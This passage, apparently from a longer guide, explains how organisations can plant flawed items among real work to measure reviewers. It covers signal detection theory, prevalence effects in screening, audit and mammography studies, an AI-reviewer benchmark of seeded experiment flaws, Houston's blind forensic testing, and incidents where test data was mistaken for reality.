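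Hofer and Schwaninger suggest that testers might drop the easiest and hardest items. This helps when comparing people, but not when estimating how many real errors get through, because real errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. An organisation that wants to do both can keep items of every difficulty and compare people only on the middle ones.

### Planting errors in judgement work

Many reviewers check other people's reasoning, where what counts as an error is less clear-cut than whether a gun is a prohibited item. Audit firms are the best-studied case. Auditors record their tests and conclusions in working papers, which more senior colleagues review before the firm signs off on a client's accounts. To study these reviews, researchers write a fictional set of working papers, plant errors in it and count how many each auditor finds. Auditors seldom find more than half.

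The planted errors are either mechanical or conceptual. A mechanical error is a slip in carrying out the work, such as a column that doesn't add up or a reference to the wrong document. A conceptual error is a fault in the reasoning, such as a test that could not have revealed the problem it was meant to find. Junior auditors tend to find more of the mechanical errors, and senior auditors more of the conceptual ones. A junior and a senior working together find more errors than two auditors of the same rank. The usual explanation is that auditors of different ranks organise their knowledge of errors differently, but Harding (2010), in *Understanding the structure of audit workpaper error knowledge*, noted that nobody had tested this explanation directly.

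Differences between ranks may also reflect recent practice. Carrasco (2016) found that junior auditors who had prepared basic audit work before reviewing caught more of the planted mechanical errors than those who had only reviewed.

Bamber and Ramsay ran an experiment to test whether it helps to have each rank of reviewer look only for the kind of error it may be better at finding. *An Investigation of the Effects of Specialization in Audit Workpaper Review* (1997) reports that the professional literature recommended this, although surveys suggested that every rank commonly checked everything. In *Workpaper Reviews*, their summary for practising accountants, Bamber and Ramsay reported that specialising didn't make audits more efficient.

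Because of this pattern, the mix of planted errors can determine which reviewer scores higher. Suppose, using invented figures, that a junior reviewer catches 70% of mechanical errors and 30% of conceptual ones, while a manager catches 50% and 60%. If 80% of the planted errors are mechanical, the junior catches 62% overall and the manager 52%. If 40% are mechanical, the junior catches 46% and the manager 56%. It is safer to report the hit rates for the two error types separately, and to combine them only in the proportions in which the errors occur in real work.

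Testers will be tempted to plant too many mechanical errors, such as a changed digit in a total, because these are easy to make and nobody can dispute them. A convincing conceptual error takes an expert to write, and another expert may argue that it isn't an error.

Researchers have also planted errors in scientific papers, in recent work mostly to test AI reviewers. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes several such tests, which, like other seeded items, use either invented or real errors. For FLAWS, researchers inserted errors that undermine the papers' claims. SPOT uses real errors that led to corrections or retractions after publication. The original reviewers missed all of these errors and someone later noticed them, so they are not a fair sample of the errors that reviewers meet.

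### Checking that a planted flaw is a real flaw

If a planted flaw isn't really a flaw, the test counts a reviewer's correct approval as a miss. If 14 of 100 seeded items are actually sound, a reviewer who judges every item correctly will reject 86 and appear to miss 14%.

Ebadian and colleagues, from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, faced this problem when they tested how well AI models judge the design of machine-learning experiments. They built 1,858 pairs of experiment proposals. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is the same text with a single flaw added. The flaw typically changes only 2% of a description of about 1,050 words. In one example, the altered design adjusts the AI system's settings on the same data later used to test it, which makes the system look more accurate than it is.

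The original proposal only has to be better than the altered version, which is much easier to establish than that it has no faults. A tester who counts rejected originals as false alarms can't rely on this comparison, because the reviewer may have found a fault that was already there.

The team planned each flaw before editing the text, so that the change would affect the method and not just the wording. AI models then checked every pair and rejected those in which the altered detail matched another version of the experiment in the paper, one experiment could satisfy both descriptions, a reader needed the original paper to spot the flaw, or clumsy wording revealed which version was altered.

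Because the same kind of software had written and checked the flaws, the team had people examine 210 pairs. Most had completed graduate-level courses in machine learning, and nine were advanced doctoral students or PhD graduates. The check had two stages:

- The validator saw both proposals in random order, with the differences highlighted, and chose the sounder one or marked the comparison as unclear, giving reasons.
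- The validator then learned which proposal was altered and what the intended flaw was, and judged the flaw *valid* (real and serious enough to make the original clearly better), *ambiguous* or *invalid*.

The validators judged 166 of the 210 flaws valid, 27 ambiguous and 17 invalid. The team had deliberately included many pairs that the strongest AI models got wrong, so it weighted the results to match the full set. The weighted estimate was 86% valid, with a margin of error from 81% to 91%.

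| How many of three strong AI models chose the original in both orders | Pairs checked by people | Flaws judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 41 | 38 (93%) |

The pairs that every model got wrong were the least likely to contain a real flaw. The team had also removed pairs that models found easy. A tester might do the same to avoid a library that everyone passes, but any such filter keeps defective items along with hard ones. If nearly every reviewer "misses" an item, testers need to check that it contains a real flaw before blaming the reviewers.

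Validators usually rejected a flaw because they saw the altered method as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off. Others thought the change was too slight to matter, or that the description left out something they needed. A benefits office would meet the same objections if it planted a "wrong" decision in an area where the rules give officials some discretion.

The blind first stage matters because people who already know the intended answer find it easy to agree with. Validators favoured the original in 123 cases, and they judged the flaw valid in 114 of these and invalid in none. In another 73 cases they preferred the altered version, but in 46 of these they accepted the flaw as valid after the reveal. Some had probably overlooked a subtle but genuine flaw, which a good test item should allow. Others may have deferred to the explanation on the screen. The verdicts don't show which happened,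 so 86% may be too high. Counting only the flaws that validators both chose correctly and judged valid gives 114 of 210, or 54%, but that is too strict because it excludes every flaw that is hard to see.

Validators' confidence is an easy way to sort the doubtful cases. They found 90% of the flaws valid when they had been highly confident in their first choice, compared with 46% when they had little confidence, but there were only 13 low-confidence cases.

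Only one validator examined each pair, so the study doesn't show how often two experts would agree. If someone could lose their job because of a result, two experts who will not take the test should judge each item separately, and the tester should drop any item the experts disagree about.

The validators' success rates would still be a poor guide to difficulty, because they knew that one version was flawed and could see the changes highlighted. A working reviewer sees one case with no warning. Even the AI models, which had no highlighting, were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each proposal alone than when they compared the two side by side. To set the difficulty, the tester has to show each item by itself to people like those who will take the test.

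## Choosing how often flawed items appear

After preparing convincing flawed items, the tester decides how many to send. In the benefits office, perhaps one recommendation in 10,000 is wrong. If the tester seeds 3% of the queue, flawed cases become about 300 times as common, and reviewers who sense the change may start rejecting more readily. Their hit rate during the test may therefore be much higher than their hit rate after it stops.

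### The criterion an ideal reviewer would choose

Imagine a reviewer who knows exactly how common flaws are and wants to make as few wrong decisions as possible. If a share *p* of the items is flawed, the odds that an item is flawed, before she looks at it, are *p* to 1 − *p*. Looking at the item multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often flawed items produce evidence of that strength than sound ones do. She should reject the item when a flaw has become more likely than not, which happens when

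likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*) / *p*

When half the items are flawed, any evidence that favours a flaw is enough to conclude that an item is probably flawed, but when only 1% are flawed, the evidence has to be more than 99 times as likely to come from a flawed item as from a sound one.

In signal detection theory, where the evidence from sound and flawed items forms two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio rises in a straight line. At a distance *x* above the midpoint between the curves, it equals d′ × *x*. The criterion c is also a distance from that midpoint, so the ideal reviewer's criterion is

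c = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] / d′

Her hit rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and her false alarm rate Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. With a d′ of 2.5 and 3% of items flawed, ln(0.97/0.03) is 3.48 and c is 1.39. Her hit rate is Φ(1.25 − 1.39), or 44%.

| Share of items flawed | Ideal criterion (c) | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 3% | 1.39 | 44% | 0.4% |
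| 1% | 1.84 | 28% | 0.1% |

An ideal reviewer misses 72% of flaws at 1% prevalence because the stricter criterion reduces her total mistakes. Among 1,000 items, 10 are flawed. With the neutral criterion, she would miss one of them and wrongly reject about 105 sound items, making about 106 mistakes. With the stricter criterion, she misses seven and wrongly rejects one sound item, making 8 mistakes.

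The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad, which nobody would do with bombs. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, the criterion becomes

c = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*k* × *p*)] / d′

With *k* at 99 and 1% of items flawed, the criterion c is zero again and the ideal reviewer catches 89% of the flawed items. When flaws are rare, making them ten times as common has almost the same effect on the criterion as making each miss ten times as serious. So if reviewers become readier to reject, a tester can't tell from their decisions alone whether they expect more flaws or have become more afraid of missing one.

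### How far people follow the ideal

People require more evidence before reporting a flaw as flaws become rarer, but the increase is smaller than the formula implies. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. An ideal reviewer who treated misses and false alarms as equally bad, and who missed 7% at the higher rate, would miss about 53% at the lower one.

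People miss more rare targets partly because they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. Habit might also explain the misses, since someone who presses "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row may press it once too often. Volunteers who can correct their last answer catch many such slips in easy searches, but Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, note that this doesn't remove the effect in difficult ones. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags held a target. The volunteers raised more false alarms, as the formula implies, but did not speed up their very frequent "target present" answers, which counts against the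 idea that haste explains everything.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) instead attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. They tested 60 members of the public, with targets in either 10% or 50% of displays. If they are right, a reviewer who misses rare flaws may need a break or a shorter queue more than a reminder that flaws exist.

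*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large difference, while their sensitivity hardly changed. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when researchers publish striking results and leave weaker ones unpublished, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed for the analysis.

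Sensitivity is also hard to measure when the criterion moves. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that evidence from bags with threats seems to vary more than evidence from harmless bags. Several researchers therefore prefer d_a, a sensitivity measure that allows for this difference. Suppose that a screener with an 80% hit rate and a 10% false alarm rate becomes stricter, with no change in skill, and his false alarm rate falls to 1%. With the difference in variability that Buser considers realistic for X-ray images, his hit rate would fall to about 58%. His d′ would rise from 2.1 to 2.5, whereas his d_a would stay the same.

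Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which may lead people to expect nothing. Without feedback, the shift disappears or reverses in some tasks. People sorting items into categories, for example, sometimes widen a category as its members become rarer, and count borderline cases they would once have let through. Office reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was right, so a benefits office can't assume that its staff miss as many rare errors as laboratory volunteers do.

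Most of the rare-target conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had a target prevalence between 2% and 5%, and few fell below 1%. One large source of data on rarer targets is Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When these items did appear, players found them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The players were not professionals, and the items may have differed in difficulty as well as frequency, but the data cover millions of searches.

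The game also shows that the rate of each kind of error matters, as well as the overall rate. Its players often encountered illegal items but still missed the rare kinds. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found the same in 2005 when they mixed common and rare targets in one search. Volunteers missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of images, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. If an office seeds errors in 3% of its queue but spreads them evenly over 100 kinds, its reviewers see each kind about three times in 10,000 cases.

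### Planted cancers in a working clinic

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were in an experiment. *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested the effect on radiologists at work. One of the three researchers, a radiologist, chose 100 mammograms with known outcomes. Fifty either showed a biopsy-confirmed cancer or were earlier images, originally read as normal, in which a cancer was visible in hindsight. The other 50 came from women who remained free of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

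Over nine months, the researchers inserted these cases into the daily screening work of 14 breast-imaging specialists at an urban hospital. The cases had fictitious names, and safeguards kept the readings out of official records. Each case went to one radiologist, so each radiologist saw only about seven. None of the radiologists reported noticing that a case was out of place. They learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final report of an abnormality.

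Cancer was present in about 0.3% of the clinic's ordinary mammograms, and the planted cases raised this to about 1%. These rates imply that the clinic read roughly 7,000 real mammograms in the period, including about 20 with cancer. The planted cancers outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one, although each radiologist saw very few planted cancers.

Nine months after the last planted case, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half the cases showed cancer.

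| | In the clinic (about 1% cancer) | In the study session (50% cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 of the 50 cancers. In the study session, all six readers found the same seven of those 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so none was impossible to see. The difference in misses was far larger than chance would normally produce, but the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

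An exam in which half the cases were flawed would have given these radiologists a miss rate of 12%, compared with 30% in their daily work. Organisations that certify reviewers with a batch of test cases could therefore seriously underestimate how much those reviewers miss on the job. However, the 30% is not the clinic's true miss rate, because the researchers chose cancers that covered a range of difficulty and included some that another reader had already missed.

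The study can't show that rarity alone caused the gap, because the setting changed along with the rate. Reporting an abnormality in the clinic meant calling a woman back for more tests, while in the study session it had no consequences. An ideal reviewer reports abnormalities more readily when false alarms do less harm, just as when cancers are more frequent. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher with apparently real patients, which would have narrowed the gap. That answers the suspicion that the radiologists tried less hard in the clinic, but it doesn't account for the harm of recalling a healthy woman.

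They also explain why they couldn't test different cancer rates in the same setting. Clinic staff would immediately notice if even 10% of mammograms showed cancer. Reproducing the clinic's rate in a laboratory would take thousands of normal images. At the pace of the study session, each radiologist would need about 150 hours to read a set containing 50 cancers at 1% prevalence.

The radiologists seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal tissue in the clinic, as well as stricter. If they had only become stricter, with no change in d′, the fall in false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised their misses from 12% to about 17%, but misses rose to 30%. Chen and Howe interpret the results the same way. However, the false alarm rate in the clinic comes from only 50 readings, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 33%, and a rate near 10% would fit a change of criterion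 alone. The criterion moved by about 0.4, whereas an ideal reviewer with the same sensitivity would have moved it by nearly 3.

### Whether planted items help people find real ones

If people miss flaws because flaws are rare, planting more should help, as Broadbent suggested in 1964. Vigilance researchers have since tried this in watchkeeping tasks. Detection declined less over a watch when they increased the number of artificial signals and kept the number of real ones constant. In those tasks, unlike in most reviewing, signals vanish if nobody responds. Screening images stay in view until the expert moves on, according to the 2016 article *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so a reviewer has time to look again.

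For images that stay in view, most remedies for missed rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, a 2017 paper, describes seven that one research team tried, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only one improved detection, which was to interrupt the search with short bursts in which half the images held a target and each answer received feedback. In the version that Chen and Howe describe, volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which held a target, and were given ten such bursts of 40 images along the way. They missed targets no more often in the ordinary stretches than in the bursts, but they also raised more false alarms.

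Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 new recruits in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, prohibited items were rare in the first three sets of bags, common in the fourth and rare again in the last. The screeners found a larger share of them in the fourth set and kept some of the gain in the last. Chen and Howe report that these screeners became more willing to raise an alarm and better at telling threats from harmless objects. In other experiments, they note, the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so an office couldn't expect one morning's practice to keep reviewers vigilant for the rest of the week.

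Scattering the planted items through the work, as TIP does, avoids that problem. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a T among 11 similar shapes. Each student did 250 ordinary searches twice, once with nothing added and once with 50 extra searches. A tenth of the ordinary searches contained a T. For half the students, the extra searches came in a single burst in the middle, with feedback. For the others, they were scattered throughout, and each contained a T and was followed by a message pointing it out. Both methods raised the hit rate on the ordinary searches, which had no feedback, and neither was clearly better.

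In a second experiment, the students looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the extra searches contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the extra searches, the more the students improved at finding it in ordinary searches, and they did not improve at finding a letter that never appeared there.

To find out why, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students. The hit rate rose from 68% to 76% with the extra searches, yet the students looked at about 17 of the 24 shapes in both cases. With the extra searches, they looked earlier at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often. A fourth experiment suggested that the benefit came from seeing the letter more often, not from the message afterwards.

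Becker and colleagues conclude that the students searched better and did not just become readier to say yes, because false alarms hardly changed. That inference is weak when false alarms are so rare. If a student's false alarm rate were 1%, a shift toward saying yes large enough to raise hits from 68% to 76% would raise false alarms only to about 1.8%, which is easy to overlook. The experiment also used far more planted items than any office would tolerate, since the extra searches raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%.

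Chen and Howe got a less hopeful result. They wanted an Australian screening service to miss fewer tumours without giving its radiologists more work. The service has two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settle disagreements. Chen and Howe asked whether one reader could replace the pair if the time saved went into extra images that always contained a target, with feedback after each. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers, mostly students, knew about the extra images in advance, as radiologists would have to.

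When the targets were letters, single readers with planted images found more of them than pairs without, with weak evidence of better sensitivity. When the targets were blurred discs that looked like tumours, the single readers again found more, but their false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. They compared one reader with planted images against two without, so their results don't show what planted images would add to an existing process. The results do suggest that planted images lead to more false alarms when flaws are hard to tell from harmless oddities, as many errors in office work are.

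### The rates airports use, and how to pick one

Buser gives the usual TIP rate as about 1% to 4% of bags. The rate at the European airport described earlier was one bag in 34, or 2.9%. Nobody appears to have derived such rates from an experiment that compared different rates at a working checkpoint.

A rough calculation shows the benefits office its options. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases a day for 220 days a year, one ordinary case in 10,000 is flawed, d′ is 2.5, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The last two columns show what an ideal reviewer would do.

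| Share of cases seeded | Seeded cases per reviewer per year | Ideal hit rate | Ideal false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 64% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 440 | 90% | 11% |
| 3% | 1,320 | 96% | 21% |

Real reviewers would shift their criterion much less than this, as the radiologists did. The table also assumes that the reviewer minds missing a seeded item as much as a real one, which may well be true of someone whose job depends on the score. A reviewer who cared only about real applicants would keep the criterion in the top row regardless of the seeded items.

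The lowest rate comes closest to ordinary work, but it gives only 44 results a year, or about four a month, which is few for judging one person. The highest rate gives plenty of results, but it makes reviewers unusually alert and may lead them to reject many sound applications, which harms applicants and slows the queue.

The right rate depends on whether the seeding is permanent. An airport that projects threats every day for years makes 3% the normal rate. If screeners can't tell projected threats from real ones, they apply the same criterion to both, so the hit rate they show with TIP running also applies to real threats. An office that seeds cases for one month and then stops can't justify its rate this way, because its score describes only that month. It should seed at the lowest rate that gives a usable result for the whole team, even if that reveals little about individuals.

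A change in the rate also takes time to take effect. CREST, a British centre for security research, notes that people learn slowly, through experience, how likely a target is. Results from the first days after a change may reflect both the old expectation and the new one, so the tester should analyse them separately. The seeded items should also cover the kinds of error that matter most, because the students in the experiments with letters improved only at finding what they had recently encountered.

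### Comparing two rates at random

Before settling on a permanent rate of seeded errors, a large organisation could test whether a high rate improves reviewing or only raises reviewers' scores on those errors. It would randomly assign reviewers to a low or a high rate, so that the two groups are similar on average in skill, experience and the cases they receive.

Suppose 200 reviewers each handle 200 ordinary cases a day for 60 working days. Half of them receive seeded items at a rate of 0.1%, or 12 each, and the other half at 3%, or about 360 each. The high-rate group receives the same 12 items as the low-rate group, called *marker items*, mixed in with its others. Comparing the groups only on the markers ensures that a difference in the items is not mistaken for a difference in the reviewers. If the low-rate group rejects 60% of the markers and the high-rate group 80%, the higher seeding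 rate has raised the rejection rate for these items by 20 percentage points. An office that seeded at 3% for a month and reported 80% would overstate its ordinary performance by about that much.

To find out whether reviewers also catch more real errors, the tester counts the real errors each group rejects. An independent checker confirms each rejection without knowing which group made it. The tester doesn't need to know how many real errors got through, because each group handles 1.2 million ordinary cases and so should receive about 120 real errors. If the high-rate group catches 96 and the low-rate group 72, the gain on seeded items has carried over in full. If both catch about 72, reviewers have learned to respond to something peculiar to the seeded items, and the higher rate has improved only their detection of those items.

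A difference of 24 would not be conclusive, because chance alone typically shifts it by about 13. To detect such a gain reliably, the trial would have to run more than twice as long or involve more than twice as many people. An organisation with ten reviewers could never detect it using real errors. It could still have each reviewer work for a period at each rate, in random order, and compare their scores on the seeded errors, but this would show only how much the rate affects those scores.

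The tester could include sound items among the markers to check whether the high-rate group was rejecting more of everything, and a few markers of a kind not seeded elsewhere to check whether the benefit extends to errors the tester hasn't thought of. The tester could then lower the high-rate group's seeding to 0.1% while continuing to insert markers. If the group's hit rate soon dropped back to 60%, the gain had depended on expecting flawed cases, and the office would have to keep seeding at 3% to maintain it. If the hit rate stayed near 80%, the reviewers had learned something lasting, and an occasional period of heavy seeding might be enough.

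## Putting flawed items into live work without doing harm

Each false case the benefits office seeds has to reach a reviewer and then be removed before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, if the reviewer misses the flaw, the office may pay an applicant who doesn't exist. If she catches it, she may report a fraud, and the police may waste days on it.

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which examines evidence mainly for the city's police, has disguised test samples as evidence from real crimes since 2015. Its paper *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the programme in detail. The tests are called blind proficiency tests because the analysts don't know they are being tested. The programme began with blood samples from suspected drunk drivers and by 2018 also covered drugs, firearms, fingerprints, DNA, phones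 and video.

### Who knows about the test

The people who prepare Houston's tests work in a Quality Division that reports directly to the laboratory's executives and does no casework. Analysts know that the programme exists but not which cases are tests.

A few others have to know more. Firearms managers make the test bullets. Fingerprint managers assign most of the test cases, so that no examiner keeps seeing the same false name. Analysts can see which police officer requested an examination, so Quality Division staff submit requests in the names of officers who have agreed to this. They then tell the officer about the case, because an analyst who called with a question might discover the test if the officer didn't recognise it. The laboratory also has case managers who act as intermediaries between the police and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through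 Blind Testing*, in the *Houston Law Review*, treats this arrangement as a precondition for blind testing.

The benefits office would need a similar small group that includes the tester, someone in the payments team who can stop a false award, and a senior manager who can confirm at any time that a case is a test. The reviewers' supervisors should stay outside it if possible, since US airports got better results when they tested their own officers than when headquarters tested them.

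### Disguising and tracking the item

Before the first tests, the Quality Division studied what police usually submit, including the packaging, the offences and the wording of requests. For each false case, staff take a genuine case number from the police records system, generate a name and date of birth with a website, and pick a real street in Houston. They put blood with a known alcohol level into the same kit officers use, after removing the supplier's label. They deliver the evidence to the police property room so that it reaches the laboratory the same way real evidence does.

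Analysts still recognised some of the tests. The table leaves out 40 firearms cases in which examiners knew they were being tested.

| Work tested, September 2015 to December 2018 | Tests completed | Tests that analysts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Blood alcohol | 381 | 13 (3%) |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 (11%) |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 (9%) |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 (1%) |
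| DNA, phones, audio and video | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 861 | 51 (6%) |

Small details gave the tests away. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so staff began to write messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. Two analysts who worked near each other received portions of the same drug sample and noticed their results were almost identical. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another thought a gun "smelled familiar" and guessed correctly that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun before.

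The 6% counts only the tests that analysts reported. To encourage reporting, the laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card for each correct guess and charges a dollar for each wrong one, and analysts must explain what made them suspicious. The reward helps the tester improve the disguise, but Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that it also made analysts unusually alert to the programme.

The tester also needs a record of the right answer that survives the examination. In *Blind testing in firearms*, Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022) describe how Houston's staff mark test bullets with ultraviolet ink, which examiners can't see while they work, to show which gun fired each one. They had to exclude 12 comparisons because the ink had rubbed off or nobody had applied it. The answer key can also be wrong. In one test an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in what should have been pure cocaine,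 because the Quality Division had contaminated the sample. An organisation should therefore check the item again before it blames the reviewer.

### Stopping the item and cleaning the record

Houston's test evidence could do harm if it entered a police database. For example, a staff member's fingerprint might bring up her real name in a burglary case. The laboratory got permission to enter five sets of fingerprints in the local database under false names. It uses only property and non-violent crimes for its fingerprint tests, because its rules require staff to search those prints only in the local database. An internal list of staff and purchased DNA profiles keeps test profiles out of the national DNA database, and test cartridge cases bypass the national ballistics database. As a result, the tests cannot reveal errors in national searches.

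The more seeded cases a tester sends, the more reliable the stop has to be. Suppose the benefits office has ten reviewers who each handle 200 cases a day for 220 days a year, and 3% of the cases are seeded. That makes 13,200 seeded cases a year. If reviewers miss 20% of them, the office has to stop 2,640 false awards. A stop that fails once in 1,000 times would let through two or three. If one real case in 10,000 is flawed, the same reviewers would receive about 43 real flawed cases a year and miss about nine. The test would therefore increase the number of errors that reach the public by more than a quarter. With a second stop that also fails once in 1,000 times, and for unrelated reasons, a false award would get through about once in 380 years. The two stops must not both rely on the hidden label that marks test cases, because a software update that erased the label would defeat both.

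When to withdraw a planted error depends on what the organisation wants to measure. A payments office could cancel a false case as soon as the reviewer decides, but then it wouldn't learn whether a later check would have caught a wrong approval. To test every check, it has to let the case run to the last step before money leaves the account. If a hospital pharmacy planted a wrong dose among real prescriptions, the last step would come just before the medicine left for the ward, and someone would have to be there to take it back. When a missed error could do that much harm, it is better to withdraw it early, even though this tests fewer of the checks.

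Test items that reviewers reject also need to be stopped before they lead to further action. A benefits reviewer should learn at once that a case she rejected was a test, as the radiologists in the mammography study did, so that she doesn't start a fraud inquiry. If she misses the error, she can be told at the end of the measuring period, provided that the case was stopped before it took effect.

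After that, the tester has to remove the item from everything it has affected. Suppose an auditor enters an invented invoice in a live accounting system to see whether the controls catch it. Reversing the invoice corrects the total but leaves two entries in the ledger, and an accountant who finds them a year later has to be able to tell what they were. In the benefits office, false cases would distort the backlog figures, average waiting time and override rate. If the AI system learns from reviewers' decisions, a flawed case that a reviewer approved could teach it to repeat the flaw.

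Testers can find out whether any test cases have gone missing by counting them. Houston had submitted 973 test cases by the end of 2018 and completed 901, so 72 should still have been in progress. If a tester finds a different number of open cases than expected, he should stop sending more until the counts match.

### Announced and disguised samples

Most laboratories test their analysts with *announced* samples, usually bought from an outside company. Analysts can recognise these by the packaging and paperwork even if nobody tells them. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, a paper on veterinary laboratories, gives two reasons why announced samples produce better results than routine work. A laboratory may analyse the test sample several times and report the average, though it analyses a real sample only once. Some laboratories reportedly also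 put other work aside and recalibrate their instruments for the test.

In a 1977 study in the United States, laboratories received both disguised samples and samples they knew were tests. Hundl and colleagues report that laboratories made more errors on the disguised samples, both by missing what was there and by reporting what was not, but they don't give the size of the difference. Forensic methods have also changed a great deal since then. Similarly, radiologists in the mammography study missed more cancers in their daily work than in the study session, but the share of cases with cancer differed as well. A clean comparison would give the same items to similar reviewers at the same rate and tell only half of the reviewers that they were being tested.

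Houston's results don't settle the matter. The laboratory rated all 901 completed cases satisfactory, and if that meant no errors, the true error rate would probably be below one in 300. But "satisfactory" is a lenient standard. In one test of the drug analysts, the supervisor and the analyst both overlooked a ticked box on the submission form requesting a fingerprint examination of the packaging, and the drug analysis made that examination impossible. The case was still rated satisfactory, though the test had found a weakness, and the laboratory responded by having the technicians who deliver the evidence check for a ticked box as well.

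The firearms results show the same problem. In 51 disguised cases, examiners never wrongly matched a bullet or cartridge case to a gun or wrongly ruled one out. But they answered "inconclusive" in 43% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer (225 of 529). Neuman and colleagues' figure of 40.3% also counts 29 items that were unfit for comparison. When the two items came from different guns, examiners said so only 26% of the time. Many of the samples were deliberately difficult, and the laboratory's rules allow "inconclusive" as an answer, so these answers are not errors. Announced tests, in which nearly every sample has a clear answer, would have revealed little about how often examiners can't decide.

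Hundl and colleagues also cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can reduce error rates by up to 46%, depending on the test taker's bias and the penalties for mistakes. Their own programme recorded no errors, so it can't confirm this figure.

### When people mistake a test for reality

On 19 April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's Hartsfield-Jackson airport saw what looked like a bomb on her X-ray screen. It was a projected image, but nothing happened when she pressed the button that should have revealed this. AviationPros' *Glitch Caused Atlanta Airport Shutdown* attributes this explanation to Kip Hawley, then head of the TSA. The software normally displays the words "This is a test" after a short delay, according to Schneier (2006) in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*. Staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing, but they could not rule out a bomb they had missed.

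The screener alerted her supervisor at 1:15 p.m., and the checkpoints stayed closed until 3:40, according to the Associated Press' *Security scare disrupts planes* (2006). At least 120 flights were affected, and arriving flights were at least 90 minutes late. Schneier describes an evacuation of the whole airport, but according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Suspicious Device Shuts Down Atlanta Airport Security Checkpoints* (2006), the airport stayed open and unscreened passengers could not reach their gates. That day, a TSA spokeswoman told reporters that staff had detected a possible homemade bomb.

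Hawley apologised for the delays but said he was pleased with the screeners. He was right to be, because without the message identifying the image as a test, they had to assume that the bomb was real. The weakness was that the same software both inserted the image and revealed it as a test. A supervisor who could look up the inserted images in a separate log could probably have confirmed within minutes that there was no bomb.

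The false alarm at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, was far more dangerous. On 9 November 1979, its screens showed a massive Soviet attack. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) attributes this to test scenario data that accidentally entered the live warning computers. Newspapers reported at the time that someone had loaded the wrong training tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test the computers, and it inexplicably reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

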